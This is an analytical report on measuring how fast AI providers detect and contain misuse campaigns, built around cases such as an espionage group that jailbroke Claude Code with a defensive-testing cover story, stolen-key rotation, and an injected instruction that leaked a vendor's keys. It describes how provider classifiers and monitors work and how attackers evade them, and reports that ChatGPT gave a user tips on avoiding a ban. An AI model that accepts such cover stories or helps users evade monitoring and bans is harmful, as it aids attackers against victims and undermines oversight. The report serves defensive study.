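# Measuring how fast AI providers detect and shut down misuse campaigns

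## How AI providers find and stop misuse campaigns

An AI provider is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft, that runs AI models as an online service and can monitor its users and cut them off. People reach the models through a chat window, a coding tool, or an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests. When someone downloads an open-weight model, one whose files anyone may copy, and runs it on a private machine, no provider is monitoring that use.

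Some users of AI services use them for hacking, fraud or covert propaganda. Providers look for these users and close their accounts. Every few months, some providers also publish a threat report, which describes selected campaigns they disrupted. OpenAI has done this since 2024. How fast a provider detects and removes these users affects how much damage they do, but outsiders can't easily compare how fast different providers are.

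### Campaigns and single bad requests

A misuse campaign is the sustained, connected use of a model by one actor or group for a harmful purpose, often through several accounts. Someone who asks a chatbot for a computer virus once and gives up when refused is not running a campaign. The difference matters because the individual requests in a campaign can look ordinary.

In September 2025, Anthropic found a group, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using its Claude Code tool to attempt break-ins at about thirty companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model that it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security firm.

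Scams can also involve requests that look harmless on their own. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Cambodia, whose users ran fake dating profiles and posed as investment experts and police officers. Many of their requests were for translation. An investigator can recognize a request to translate a romantic message as part of the fraud only after seeing that the sender is fictitious and will soon recommend a gold-trading scheme.

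An influence operation is a covert attempt to sway public opinion, usually behind false identities. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one such operation, a cluster of accounts that the company named "Data Center Bandwagon". The users, probably in China, posed as Americans and generated comments and images blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. Many real Americans hold that view and could ask ChatGPT to help them express it, but the context revealed the operation. Users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, asked for posts in the voices of invented Americans, and uploaded a work report about building social media accounts that platforms would not detect. Most of the posts drew little or no response.

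### From a flagged request to a closed account

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps in its work on misuse campaigns: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Other providers describe a similar process, with differences that matter for speed.

The first step is mostly automatic. A classifier is a program, now often a language model, that sorts text into categories such as "probable malware" or "nothing wrong". *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) says the company can run several classifiers at once, each checking for one type of harm during the conversation. OpenAI also uses blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material.

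When a classifier flags possible misuse, the provider can intervene during the conversation. Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model away from producing harmful content such as spam, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the response. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis of accounts that Anthropic had banned, reports that the company now blocks individual requests for some activities, such as ransomware development, on its most capable models. Separately, the model's training may lead it to refuse before any outside filter intervenes.

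A single exchange may not show whether a user is misusing a model. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing software or running a click farm that cheats advertisers. The paper's method first condenses each exchange to a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together and writes a report that describes the overall pattern and lists the exchanges a human should review. The report typically covers a single user, so linking several accounts to one campaign takes a separate step.

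Microsoft uses two separate kinds of checks on Foundry, its service for business customers. Filters examine each prompt and answer in real time, while an abuse-monitoring system looks for recurring behaviour. If that system finds signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts for review, first by an AI model and then, if necessary, by Microsoft staff.

Staff have to review flags because a flagged conversation may be harmless. Anthropic found that its nuclear weapons classifier had flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, and cleared them after a summarising system had analysed several together. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained reviewers assess users who may be planning violence. The reviewers read the flagged exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and can then dismiss the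 flag, escalate the case for closer study, or decide to ban the user.

To investigate a campaign, providers also need records that show which other accounts belong to the same people. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a provider that checks each interaction and then discards it will miss the connection. Anthropic therefore began keeping data for 30 days with its Fable 5 model. Google keeps prompts and answers for 55 days on the Gemini API, its service for developers. Google Cloud may log prompts for most models on its business platform only after a classifier has found something suspicious, and it exempts customers on one type of contract from that logging by default.

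Many of Anthropic's corporate customers, especially in regulated industries, found the 30-day rule hard to accept. Anthropic responded with a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage and sends any flags to the customer's staff, with no Anthropic employee reviewing them. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that in August 2026 OpenAI announced a system for monitoring without retaining prompts. Under Anthropic's system, its software raises the flags and the customer's staff decide what they mean, so it isn't obvious whether a response time would measure Anthropic's speed or the customer's.

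Once a provider finds misuse, it can ban the account, which means closing it because its user broke the provider's rules. For ordinary violations, a ban usually comes only after milder measures. Google's *Abuse monitoring* page for the Gemini API lists an email to the user, temporary limits on use, a temporary suspension and, as a last resort, permanent closure. In 2024, an automated OpenAI system counted each account's violations and sent warnings before termination. Providers usually treat campaigns more harshly. Once OpenAI decides that a user has committed a bannable offence, it aims to revoke access immediately, and it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. In the espionage case, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, over about ten days, while it was still investigating the extent of the operation.

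Finally, the provider may tell others about the campaign. Anthropic notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities during those ten days. OpenAI shared technical signs of the Cambodian network with industry partners and relevant authorities. Both companies also use what they learn to improve their safeguards, so even a slow investigation may help them discover later campaigns sooner.

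### How a case begins

An automated flag, as in the sequence above, is one of three ways a case can start. A provider's investigators may also look for misuse themselves. Anthropic's staff compare unusual spikes in account activity with normal use, check the company's own records for signs of attacks reported elsewhere, and watch hacker forums and messaging platforms. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 describes a similar search for scams by its investigators.

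The third way providers find campaigns is through outside tips. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, where the scammers had some of their conversations with targets. Users can also send reports, which OpenAI promises on its *Transparency & content moderation* page to review "as quickly as possible", without giving a specific timeframe.

How a provider learned of a campaign matters for judging how fast it acted. A provider that bans a network two days after a tip has responded promptly to the tip, but the network may have been active on the service for months. If an outsider spotted it first, that suggests the provider's own detection had missed it. A figure that combines tips with automated flags would hide this.

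### Blocking a request, banning an account, ending a campaign

People speak loosely of "stopping" misuse, and the word covers three quite different achievements.

A provider can block a request in seconds, but this denies the user only one answer, and the user can then rephrase. When the operators of Data Center Bandwagon asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, the model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks, but it still wrote comments about electricity prices for the same cluster.

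Banning an account removes only one point of access, because a group can continue through any other accounts it has or try to open new ones. Sometimes attackers use someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how criminals connected with the ShinyHunters extortion group stole companies' API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use the model. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, while their activity appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

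A campaign ends only when the people behind it stop, and a provider can seldom make them stop on its own. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that had come back after an earlier disruption and was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. Groups may also move to open-weight models on their own machines, where no provider can monitor or block their use.

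The most anyone can reasonably time is containment, which is when the provider cuts off the last account it then knows to be part of the campaign. If the same actor gets back in afterwards, that counts as a return. A provider that contains campaigns quickly achieves little if half of them return within a week.

### Why outsiders want to compare speed

Suppose a fraud ring sends its first rule-breaking request on 1 March. The provider opens a case on 20 March and closes the last account it knows about on 24 March. The time to detect is 19 days and the time to contain is 4 days, so the exposure time, during which the ring could use the model, is 23 days. Outsiders would want to know these three durations, but in real cases each of the dates can be hard to determine.

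For victims, even a delay of hours may matter. In one of the ShinyHunters break-ins that Anthropic investigated, the intruders went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Detecting such a group in two days would be too late for that company but might protect later victims. Scams move more slowly, but each extra week online gives the scammers time to reach more people. OpenAI thinks the Cambodian network may have dealt with hundreds of targets.

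Business customers also care how quickly providers catch misuse, because a thief who steals an API key acts in the customer's name. Other providers care because an early discovery at one company can become an early warning at another. OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work. Regulators have begun to demand reports. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires providers of online services to publish what they do about illegal and rule-breaking content, including how they respond to government orders and user notices. To tell diligent providers from negligent ones, regulators need figures that are defined the same way at each.

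The most readily available number is the enforcement count, a published total of actions such as accounts banned in six months. It doesn't measure how quickly the provider acted. A provider that bans 1,000 accounts after a month of abuse from each has a higher count than one that bans 200 within an hour, but has probably allowed far more harm. The count also doesn't show how many campaigns were involved, since 1,000 accounts might belong to 1,000 lone fraudsters or to a few organised groups. Quick bans can even inflate the count if a persistent group opens a new account each time it loses one.

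Providers also differ in their rules for closing accounts. Google treats closing a Gemini API account as a last resort, and OpenAI tells individual users that it bans accounts only in very limited circumstances, preferring to warn them or block the response. Two providers facing identical abuse could therefore publish very different totals. The abuse they face will also differ, because the case mix, meaning the blend of easy and hard, mild and severe campaigns, depends on what each provider's models can do and who uses them.

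Even a careful study of banned accounts leaves open how quickly the provider finds and stops misuse. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They covered only some of the accounts banned in that period, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail about their methods to classify them. The share that the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They attributed the rise mainly to changes in what attackers were doing, but said better detection may have contributed. A rise in the total number of bans is similarly ambiguous, because it could reflect more abuse or better detection.

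## When a campaign counts as begun, detected and shut down

The fraud ring in the earlier example had three clear dates. Real campaigns involve more events, and investigators often identify the earliest ones last, by working backwards through the records.

The timeline starts with first abusive use, the campaign's first request that broke the provider's rules. An automated system may later raise a first flag. Detection comes when the provider opens a case, followed by the first ban and then containment. The provider may notify victims or the authorities along the way. It may publish an account of what happened weeks or months afterwards, and the same people may return at any point after containment. The order can vary. For example, an automated system can ban an account before anyone has opened a case, and a provider may warn a victim while it is still looking for more accounts.

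| Interval | Runs from | Runs to |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | First abusive use | Detection |
| Review delay | First automated flag | Detection |
| Time to contain | Detection | Containment |
| Exposure time | First abusive use | Containment |
| Time to notify | Detection | First warning to victims or authorities |
| Publication lag | Containment | Publication |
| Time to return | Containment | First renewed use by the same actor |

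Security teams measure similar intervals inside their own networks, under names such as "mean time to detect". The review delay has its own row because people use "detected" for both the automated flag and the opening of a case. Suppose a classifier had flagged the fraud ring on 3 March, two days after its first bad request, and the flag had waited in a queue until staff opened a case on 20 March. A provider that counts the flag as detection would report two days. Under the definition used here, the time to detect would be 19 days, including 17 days of review delay.

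The first abusive use is the hardest event to assign a date to, because investigators may recognize only in hindsight which request broke the rules. Hindsight is still the right standard for measuring how long the attackers were able to misuse the model, but a poor one for assigning blame. No provider could reasonably open a case over one innocent-looking request, so some delay is unavoidable, though nobody knows how much.

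How long a provider keeps records also limits how well it can date the start of a campaign. A provider that keeps prompts for 30 days can't date a first abusive use that happened 50 days ago, unless it saved that material for some other reason. Its records would begin in the middle of the campaign, so its measured time to detect would be too short. A provider that deletes prompts sooner could therefore report a shorter time to detect than one that is equally good at spotting misuse.

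### The espionage campaign of September 2025

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the group behind the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025. According to its full report, Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and issued bans and warnings over the next ten days. Neither that report nor Anthropic's shorter post of 13 November gives a start date for the misuse.

A month later, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, gave part of the answer in written testimony to Congress. He said Anthropic detected the campaign "within 2 weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). One of the company's automated systems had triggered an immediate human investigation.

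| Event | What Anthropic has published about GTG-1002's campaign |
|---|---|
| First abusive use | No date; first confirmed offensive activity came at most two weeks before detection |
| First automated flag | No date; the flag that opened the case led to an immediate investigation |
| Detection | Mid-September 2025 |
| First ban | No date; within the ten days after detection |
| Containment | No date; apparently by the end of those ten days |
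| Notification | No date; within the same ten days |
| Publication | 13 November 2025 |
| Return | No information |

The time to contain was therefore about ten days or less, assuming the last ban fell within the period Anthropic describes. Publication came about two months after detection and roughly seven weeks after containment. The review delay was close to zero for the flag that led to the case, though it is unclear from Anthropic's accounts whether staff had dismissed an earlier flag.

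Detection seems to have taken at most two weeks, and adding the ten days gives an exposure time of at most 24 days. But both figures count from the first *confirmed offensive* activity, and abusive use may have begun earlier. Before attacking anyone, the operators had to invent a cover story and get the model to accept it. If any of those requests broke Anthropic's rules, the true time to detect was longer than the testimony suggests. The figures also exclude any earlier activity that investigators suspected but couldn't establish. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues attackers' methods, dates the whole campaign to September 2025, which would fit a short interval, but its entry draws on Anthropic's account and so isn't independent confirmation.

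Graham described a network of many accounts but didn't say how many, so outsiders can't tell whether the first ban removed most of the group's access or hardly any.

In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Lee, who heads research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, thought two weeks was fast given how hard the campaign was to spot, but added that the attackers could keep attempting break-ins throughout. Part of Lee's argument rests on a rate of thousands of requests per second, a figure that Anthropic had corrected the day after publication to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. The argument still holds at the lower rate. In Anthropic's worked examples, Claude needed one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness and two to six hours to extract a database. At the slow end, the two steps take ten hours, so two weeks is enough time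 for more than thirty such rounds against a single target, and the group attacked several in parallel.

Containment may also have done only part of what the victims needed. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to victims' networks to other teams to use after the initial break-ins. Closing Claude accounts doesn't remove a back door from a company's network. The company has to remove it, and must first know that it may be there. For break-ins, the time to notify victims can therefore matter more than the time to contain the campaign. In this case, outsiders know only that the warnings went out at some point in those ten days.

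Even the published dates can be inconsistent. In a June 2026 post, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that the company had "disrupted" the campaign in November 2025. Elsewhere in the post, they say Anthropic reported on the campaign that month, which fits the other accounts. Using November as the disruption date would overstate the time to contain the campaign by more than a month.

### When the attacker uses a customer's key

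The definitions so far assume that attackers have accounts of their own. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described several who used other people's.

The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen API key for about three weeks. The report also covers GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist wrote a scanner that searched public software containers for exposed keys and checked which ones worked. The hacktivist's software then rotated among the working keys, so that its requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, and the hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

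When a campaign uses keys stolen from a customer, closing the customer's account would punish a victim and might break software that the customer's own users depend on. The provider can revoke the stolen keys instead. For these campaigns, containment should mean the moment when every stolen key known at that point has stopped working. A count of banned accounts might miss such a campaign entirely.

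A stolen key may have been in honest use for a year before the theft, so the abuse starts with the intruder's first request. To find that request, the provider has to separate the intruder's traffic from the legitimate user's, which the intruder has deliberately mixed together. Strictly, the abuse began when the hacktivist's scanner tested whether a key worked, but a single test request would be very hard to pick out afterwards.

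A stolen key can also be abused for less time than the campaign lasts. The ShinyHunters affiliates were already carrying out attacks when they obtained a victim's keys and moved that work onto them, and Anthropic also banned accounts associated with the group. The three weeks therefore cover only part of the campaign. Anthropic doesn't explain what ended that period. Three weeks is roughly the exposure time for that key if Anthropic's staff spotted the intruder, but it reflects the customer's alertness if the customer noticed an odd bill and replaced the key. The hacktivist's month is closer to a full exposure time because the entire campaign ran on stolen keys, but Anthropic doesn't give the dates when that campaign started, was detected or ended.

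Revoking a stolen key may not keep the thief out for long. Anthropic also described criminals who posed as cheap resellers of AI access and got customers to install software that stole their credentials. If the victim or provider reset a stolen key, the software could steal the replacement from the same machine. A provider might revoke every such key within an hour of noticing it and still leave the thief with access for most of a month. To judge the provider's speed, an outsider would need to know how long it took to revoke each key and how long it took to end the whole campaign.

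### When the model refuses

In this report, a campaign begins with a request that breaks the rules, even if the model refuses it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user also asked it to edit status reports about a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the company's investigators then found online activity consistent with some of the tactics the user had described. The wider effort apparently continued despite the refusal, and the user's requests gave OpenAI information about it.

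If a model refused every harmful request in a campaign, the provider could still date the first one, the opening of the case and the last ban, so the time to detect and the time to contain would both be well defined. But the exposure time would be misleading, because 23 days of refusals do far less damage than 23 days of working malware. It could also make a cautious provider look slow, since staff with a long queue may sensibly leave a fully refused account until last.

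The remedy is to add a second start date, when the model first fulfilled a harmful request, and to state clearly if it never did. Determined groups probably seldom have every request refused, because they rephrase. Anthropic reported that one Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, apparently so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the user switched to attributing the claims to anonymous sources.

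### When the campaign spans several providers

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor in the same Anthropic report, fed malicious instructions to an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then revealed the vendor's keys for several providers' models. The actor used the stolen keys to keep attacking the vendor and other targets. A follow-up campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

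When a campaign uses several providers, each has its own dates for first abusive use, detection and containment. If one revokes its key on day 2 and another on day 20, the attacker has had a capable model for 20 days, and the first provider's quick response may mainly have shifted the traffic elsewhere. It would be unfair to hold the first provider responsible for all 20 days, but that is the figure that matters to the victims, and the providers would have to pool their dates to calculate it. The four-day campaign also shows that whole weeks are too coarse a unit for some attacks, since a provider could detect it "within two weeks" but ten days after it ended.

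Tips between companies further complicate the comparison. Graham testified that Anthropic took steps to share technical signs of GTG-1002 with partners, including other AI labs with which it has agreements. A lab that used those signs to find the same group on its own service would have had a large head start. Unless that lab's figures record that the case began with a tip, the provider that first investigated the group could appear slower than the lab it helped.

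### When the same people come back

Suppose the fraud ring, cut off on 24 March, opens a new account on 2 April and keeps it until 30 April. A provider that treats this as a new campaign can report two exposure times, of 23 and 28 days. A provider that reopens the old case has to report a single exposure time of 60 days, including nine when the ring was locked out. The first method makes the response look faster and the number of disrupted campaigns higher, so providers would need to agree on a rule in advance.

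The more workable rule is to keep the original containment date, since it reflects what the provider knew at the time, and to report the return alongside it with its own time to detect. If every return reopened the old case, no containment date would be final.

A return is also different from an account that the provider missed. If the ring had opened its second account on 10 March and used it throughout, the provider would never have shut the ring out, and the fault would lie in the investigation. Telling the two apart requires knowing when the second account opened, a date that the provider has and outsiders generally don't. Even the provider can identify a return only if it recognizes the person, so a provider that never recognizes anyone could truthfully report that it knows of no returns.

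### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to call the police

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had been discussing gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and banned it. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote that staff also considered telling the police but decided against it because they saw no credible and imminent planning. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, according to the German broadcaster DW.

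This case involved one person, not an organised campaign, but the timeline still applies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) confirms that OpenAI flagged and banned the account in the same month, so the time to contain was under a month and perhaps much less. By that measure alone, the response was reasonably quick.

After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found that the same person had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for spotting banned users who open new accounts had missed. O'Leary doesn't say when the second account was opened, but WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) describes it as a way around the ban, which would make it a return. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) covers a later investigation that found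 ChatGPT had offered tips on avoiding another ban. Until the shooting, OpenAI would have counted this as a contained case with no known return.

Losing access to the model hurts a scam ring that depends on ChatGPT to translate its messages. Someone planning a shooting can go ahead without a chatbot, and after a ban the provider may also lose sight of that person. For threats of violence, a ban is therefore an incomplete response unless someone has also carefully considered and decided whether to refer the user to the police. OpenAI made that decision about an account in June 2025 and has since revised its criteria. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it found it today. Referral no longer requires a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct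 contact for Canadian police, stronger detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.

Nobody has established that a call to the police would have prevented the attack. *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026), a Korean lawyer's column on the litigation, separates the admitted facts from the disputed ones. OpenAI accepts that it banned the account and didn't notify the police. The plaintiffs, who filed seven lawsuits in April 2026 and thirty more in September, allege that safety staff recommended a referral and that management chose only to ban the account. OpenAI replies that the conversations fell short of its internal threshold and denies that particular executives took part in the decision. British Columbia's government has sued separately. The Canadian Press reported in October 2026 that OpenAI is also contesting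 an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents.

The outcome probably depended on whether OpenAI's staff decided to refer the case to the police, not on how quickly they acted. In April 2026 OpenAI wrote of "how quickly violent intent can move from words to action", but here about eight months passed between the ban and the attack. A referral that took a week to prepare would still have reached the police long before the attack in February. Response times don't measure whether a provider decides to refer a case.

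A count of referrals doesn't capture it either. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown, and Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that it gave no baseline. Outsiders can't tell whether 200 is nearly all of the serious cases or a small part of them, because they don't know how many cases the reviewers considered. OpenAI had also loosened its criteria, so a rise from earlier periods wouldn't prove that it was catching a greater number of dangerous people. OpenAI has announced a Community Safety Report, and Rijo expects the first in early 2027.

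More referrals aren't necessarily better. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, compared Tumbler Ridge with a September 2026 case in which Florida police arrested a woman who had told Claude she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic had detected the messages and contacted the authorities. The researchers worry that referrals may also expose people to investigation who confided violent thoughts but had not prepared to act on them. They read 27 public documents from six American AI companies and found that none disclosed the specific facts that decide a referral. While those thresholds stay private, a provider that refers only the most obvious threats could report a very short time to notify. A more informative report would give the share of violence cases in which staff made and recorded a referral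 decision, how long they took to decide, and the threshold they applied.

### Which intervals are well defined

The time to contain is the most reliable interval because it starts and ends with the provider's own actions, which its systems can log. It can be measured for any campaign run from the attackers' own accounts, even if the model refused every request, and for campaigns that use stolen keys if revoking a key counts as cutting off access. It can still make a provider look better than it should if the provider overlooked half the accounts.

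Measuring the time to detect requires more favourable conditions. The attackers must have used their own accounts, the provider's records must go back to the start of the campaign, and someone must have defined what counts as the first abusive request. A short-lived scam network on a single service could meet all three conditions. When attackers use stolen keys, the start is an estimate, and for GTG-1002's campaign the only public figure is a limit on a narrower interval. The exposure time has the same weaknesses, and if a campaign spans several providers, calculating it requires dates from all of them.

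A provider can measure how long a banned user takes to return only if it recognizes them, so any published return rate is a minimum. For threats of violence, it is more useful to measure the time from detection to the decision on whether to refer the case to the police. In its letter on Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI dates the ban to June 2025 but doesn't say how long staff spent making that decision.

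## What security operations centres time, and what carries over

Companies were timing their responses to break-ins long before chatbots were sold. A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and responds to them. Much of the work is handling data, and MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) describes how mature centres combine several technologies to collect, analyse and store security records and present them to staff. Software raises alerts, analysts decide which are real, and responders cut off the intruder.

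An AI provider's investigators follow similar steps, so the SOC's measures are an obvious starting point for timing their work. But those measures were developed for defenders who own the network, and some make little sense otherwise.

### The measures and their rival definitions

Mean time to detect (MTTD) is the average time between the start of an attack and when the security team notices it. The result depends heavily on what counts as the start. WWT's *When a Metric Becomes the Mission* gives the example of a user who, at 10:00, runs a malicious program hidden in a spreadsheet. Security software detects it at 10:02, so the time to detect is two minutes, provided investigators find no earlier traces. If the email carrying the spreadsheet had arrived at 16:00 the day before, a team counting from delivery would report about 18 hours.

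MTTR is more ambiguous, because people disagree about what the R stands for. AirMDR's *Deciphering Security Incident Metrics* lists respond, recovery, resolve, resolution, review, repair and remediate. If a team isolates an infected laptop in an hour, deletes the last of the malware after three days and restores the final database after two weeks, its MTTR could be any of those three figures.

The current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), separates these stages. Containment prevents an incident from expanding, eradication removes what the intruder left behind, such as malware and hijacked accounts, and recovery returns systems to normal operation. The 2012 edition treated response as an occasional job for a separate team,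 usually finished within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues write that incidents are now frequent, that recovery often takes weeks or months, and that the whole organisation has to take part.

"Time to contain" has two meanings. TechTarget's *10 important incident response metrics and how to use them* includes the time to detect in the measure, which makes it equivalent to a provider's exposure time. Comparing that figure with a provider's time to contain, counted from detection, would make the provider look faster than it was.

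Dwell time is the number of days an attacker is inside a network before anyone detects the intrusion. It is almost the same as time to detect, but the term usually appears in studies of many victims, which typically report the median.

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another one on the same network. It gives defenders a deadline, since an intruder confined to one laptop is much easier to remove. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, publishes a related figure for criminals who break in and then pass the access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, instead of selling the access later.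 The second group can use that malware whenever it likes, so the 22 seconds is not how long defenders have before the damage starts.

### Mandiant's 14 days

Mandiant's dwell times come from the targeted attacks its consultants investigate. The median for 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. It was 146 days in 2015, according to Fixed Intel, so the long-term trend is still sharply downwards.

In 52% of the 2025 cases, victims found the first evidence themselves. An outside organisation told them in 34%, and the attacker did in the remaining 14%. longform.social reports a median of nine days for intrusions that victims detected themselves and 25 days for those where an outsider notified them. Outsiders mostly get the chance to notice an intrusion when the victim has failed to, so long-running cases tend to end up in their group. The 16-day gap therefore doesn't measure how much delay relying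 on outsiders causes.

The rise from 11 to 14 days is also ambiguous. Mandiant attributes it largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities. Both kinds of case had a median of 122 days. Over the same year, the share of intrusions that victims detected themselves rose from 43% to 52%. Victims may well have become better at spotting a typical intruder while Mandiant's caseload came to include more of the harder cases. An AI provider's median could rise by three days for the same reason, even if its detection of typical misuse had improved.

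DZone's *SOC Effectiveness Metrics* cites Mandiant's 14 days alongside IBM's 241 days, also for 2025. IBM's figure is about 17 times as long, but the two measure different things. IBM's is a mean, includes the time to contain, and comes from separate research on breaches.

Investigators have to date the start of an intrusion after the fact, as they do with misuse campaigns. Nelson and colleagues advise them to establish the sequence of events and which machines each event involved, and to look for traces on other likely targets as well as on machines known to be affected. To do this, investigators compare login records, file dates and network logs. They treat the earliest trace as the start of the intrusion, and finding another infected machine can make that date weeks earlier.

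Missing evidence can make the measured dwell time too short. Mandiant has seen intruders clear system logs and disguise changes to files, which can make the timeline nearly impossible to reconstruct. Intrusions that used a stealthy piece of malware called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, while organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days. Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that this leaves victims unable to tell how the intruder got in. An AI provider that deletes prompts early can underestimate dwell time in the same way.

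### The case against averages

Even with perfect dates, a mean may be weak evidence of whether a team is getting faster. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič tested this at Google with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times on randomly drawn data. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running, and the incidents were service failures, not attacks. Each run took two sets of incidents, shortened the incidents in one, and compared the mean durations to see whether they showed this known improvement.

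Often they didn't. Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes the results, and *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) gives the size of each company's record.

| Company | Incidents in 2019 | Runs in which the improvement looked like a worsening | Runs that showed a gain of at least 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 173 | 38% | 49% |
| B | 103 | 40% | 50% |
| C | 609 | 20% | 64% |

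A rough calculation shows why. Suppose cases last 10 days on average, with a standard deviation of 20 days, which is plausible when most are short and a few are very long. A new tool shortens every case by 10%, and 50 cases handled with it are compared to 50 handled without it. The tool saves one day on average, but the difference between the two means has a chance error of about 20 × √(2/50), or four days, so cases handled with the tool will have the longer average about 40% of the time. Each group would need around 2,000 cases for the tool to show an improvement in 95% of comparisons. Few providers are likely to handle that many comparable campaigns in a year.

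Nash's *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* describes the same kind of test on the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of public reports about software failures. Nash cut every duration in one group by 10% and found the same unreliable results at company after company. Only a firm with thousands of incidents came close to a reliable answer, and even there the simulation was sometimes wrong.

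By 2022 the VOID, a database of incident reports, held nearly 10,000 reports from close to 600 organisations, according to Cyentia Institute's *VOID*. Verica, the company behind the database, found no correlation between how long an incident lasted and how severe it was. Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) gives an example from 591 incidents at Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic. The longest incident of 2025 was minor and took about 18 days to resolve, while the longest critical one took under eight hours. The mean resolution time across minor and critical incidents depends mostly on how long the minor ones stay open.

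A mean resolution time can describe last year even if it can't predict next year, so Surfing Complexity goes too far when it concludes that means will "forever be useless" because a few extreme cases make them unpredictable. Davidovič and Nash were also both looking for small changes, and larger differences are easier to detect. In the example above, fewer than 100 cases per group would usually be enough to show that one provider took half as long as another, if their cases were equally hard.

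That last condition is the more serious obstacle to comparing companies. CrowdStrike's *Definition of MTTR* calls such comparisons "not fruitful", since the result depends on each organisation's systems and on the size and skill of its team. The team's skill is part of what an outsider wants to measure, but differences in systems and team size distort the comparison, however many cases are collected.

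Means also understate the length of the campaigns that affect the average victim. Brooker (2026) shows that the gap between the mean recovery time and the recovery time that customers experience grows with the variance of the durations divided by their mean. If nine misuse campaigns last a day each and a tenth lasts 91 days, the mean is 10 days. But 91 of the 100 campaign-days belong to the long campaign, so if harm is spread evenly over those days, the average victim was affected by a campaign that lasted about 83 days. The median, which Mandiant uses, is one day and would be the same however long the slowest campaign lasted, so a provider that published a median would also need to say how long its slowest cases took.

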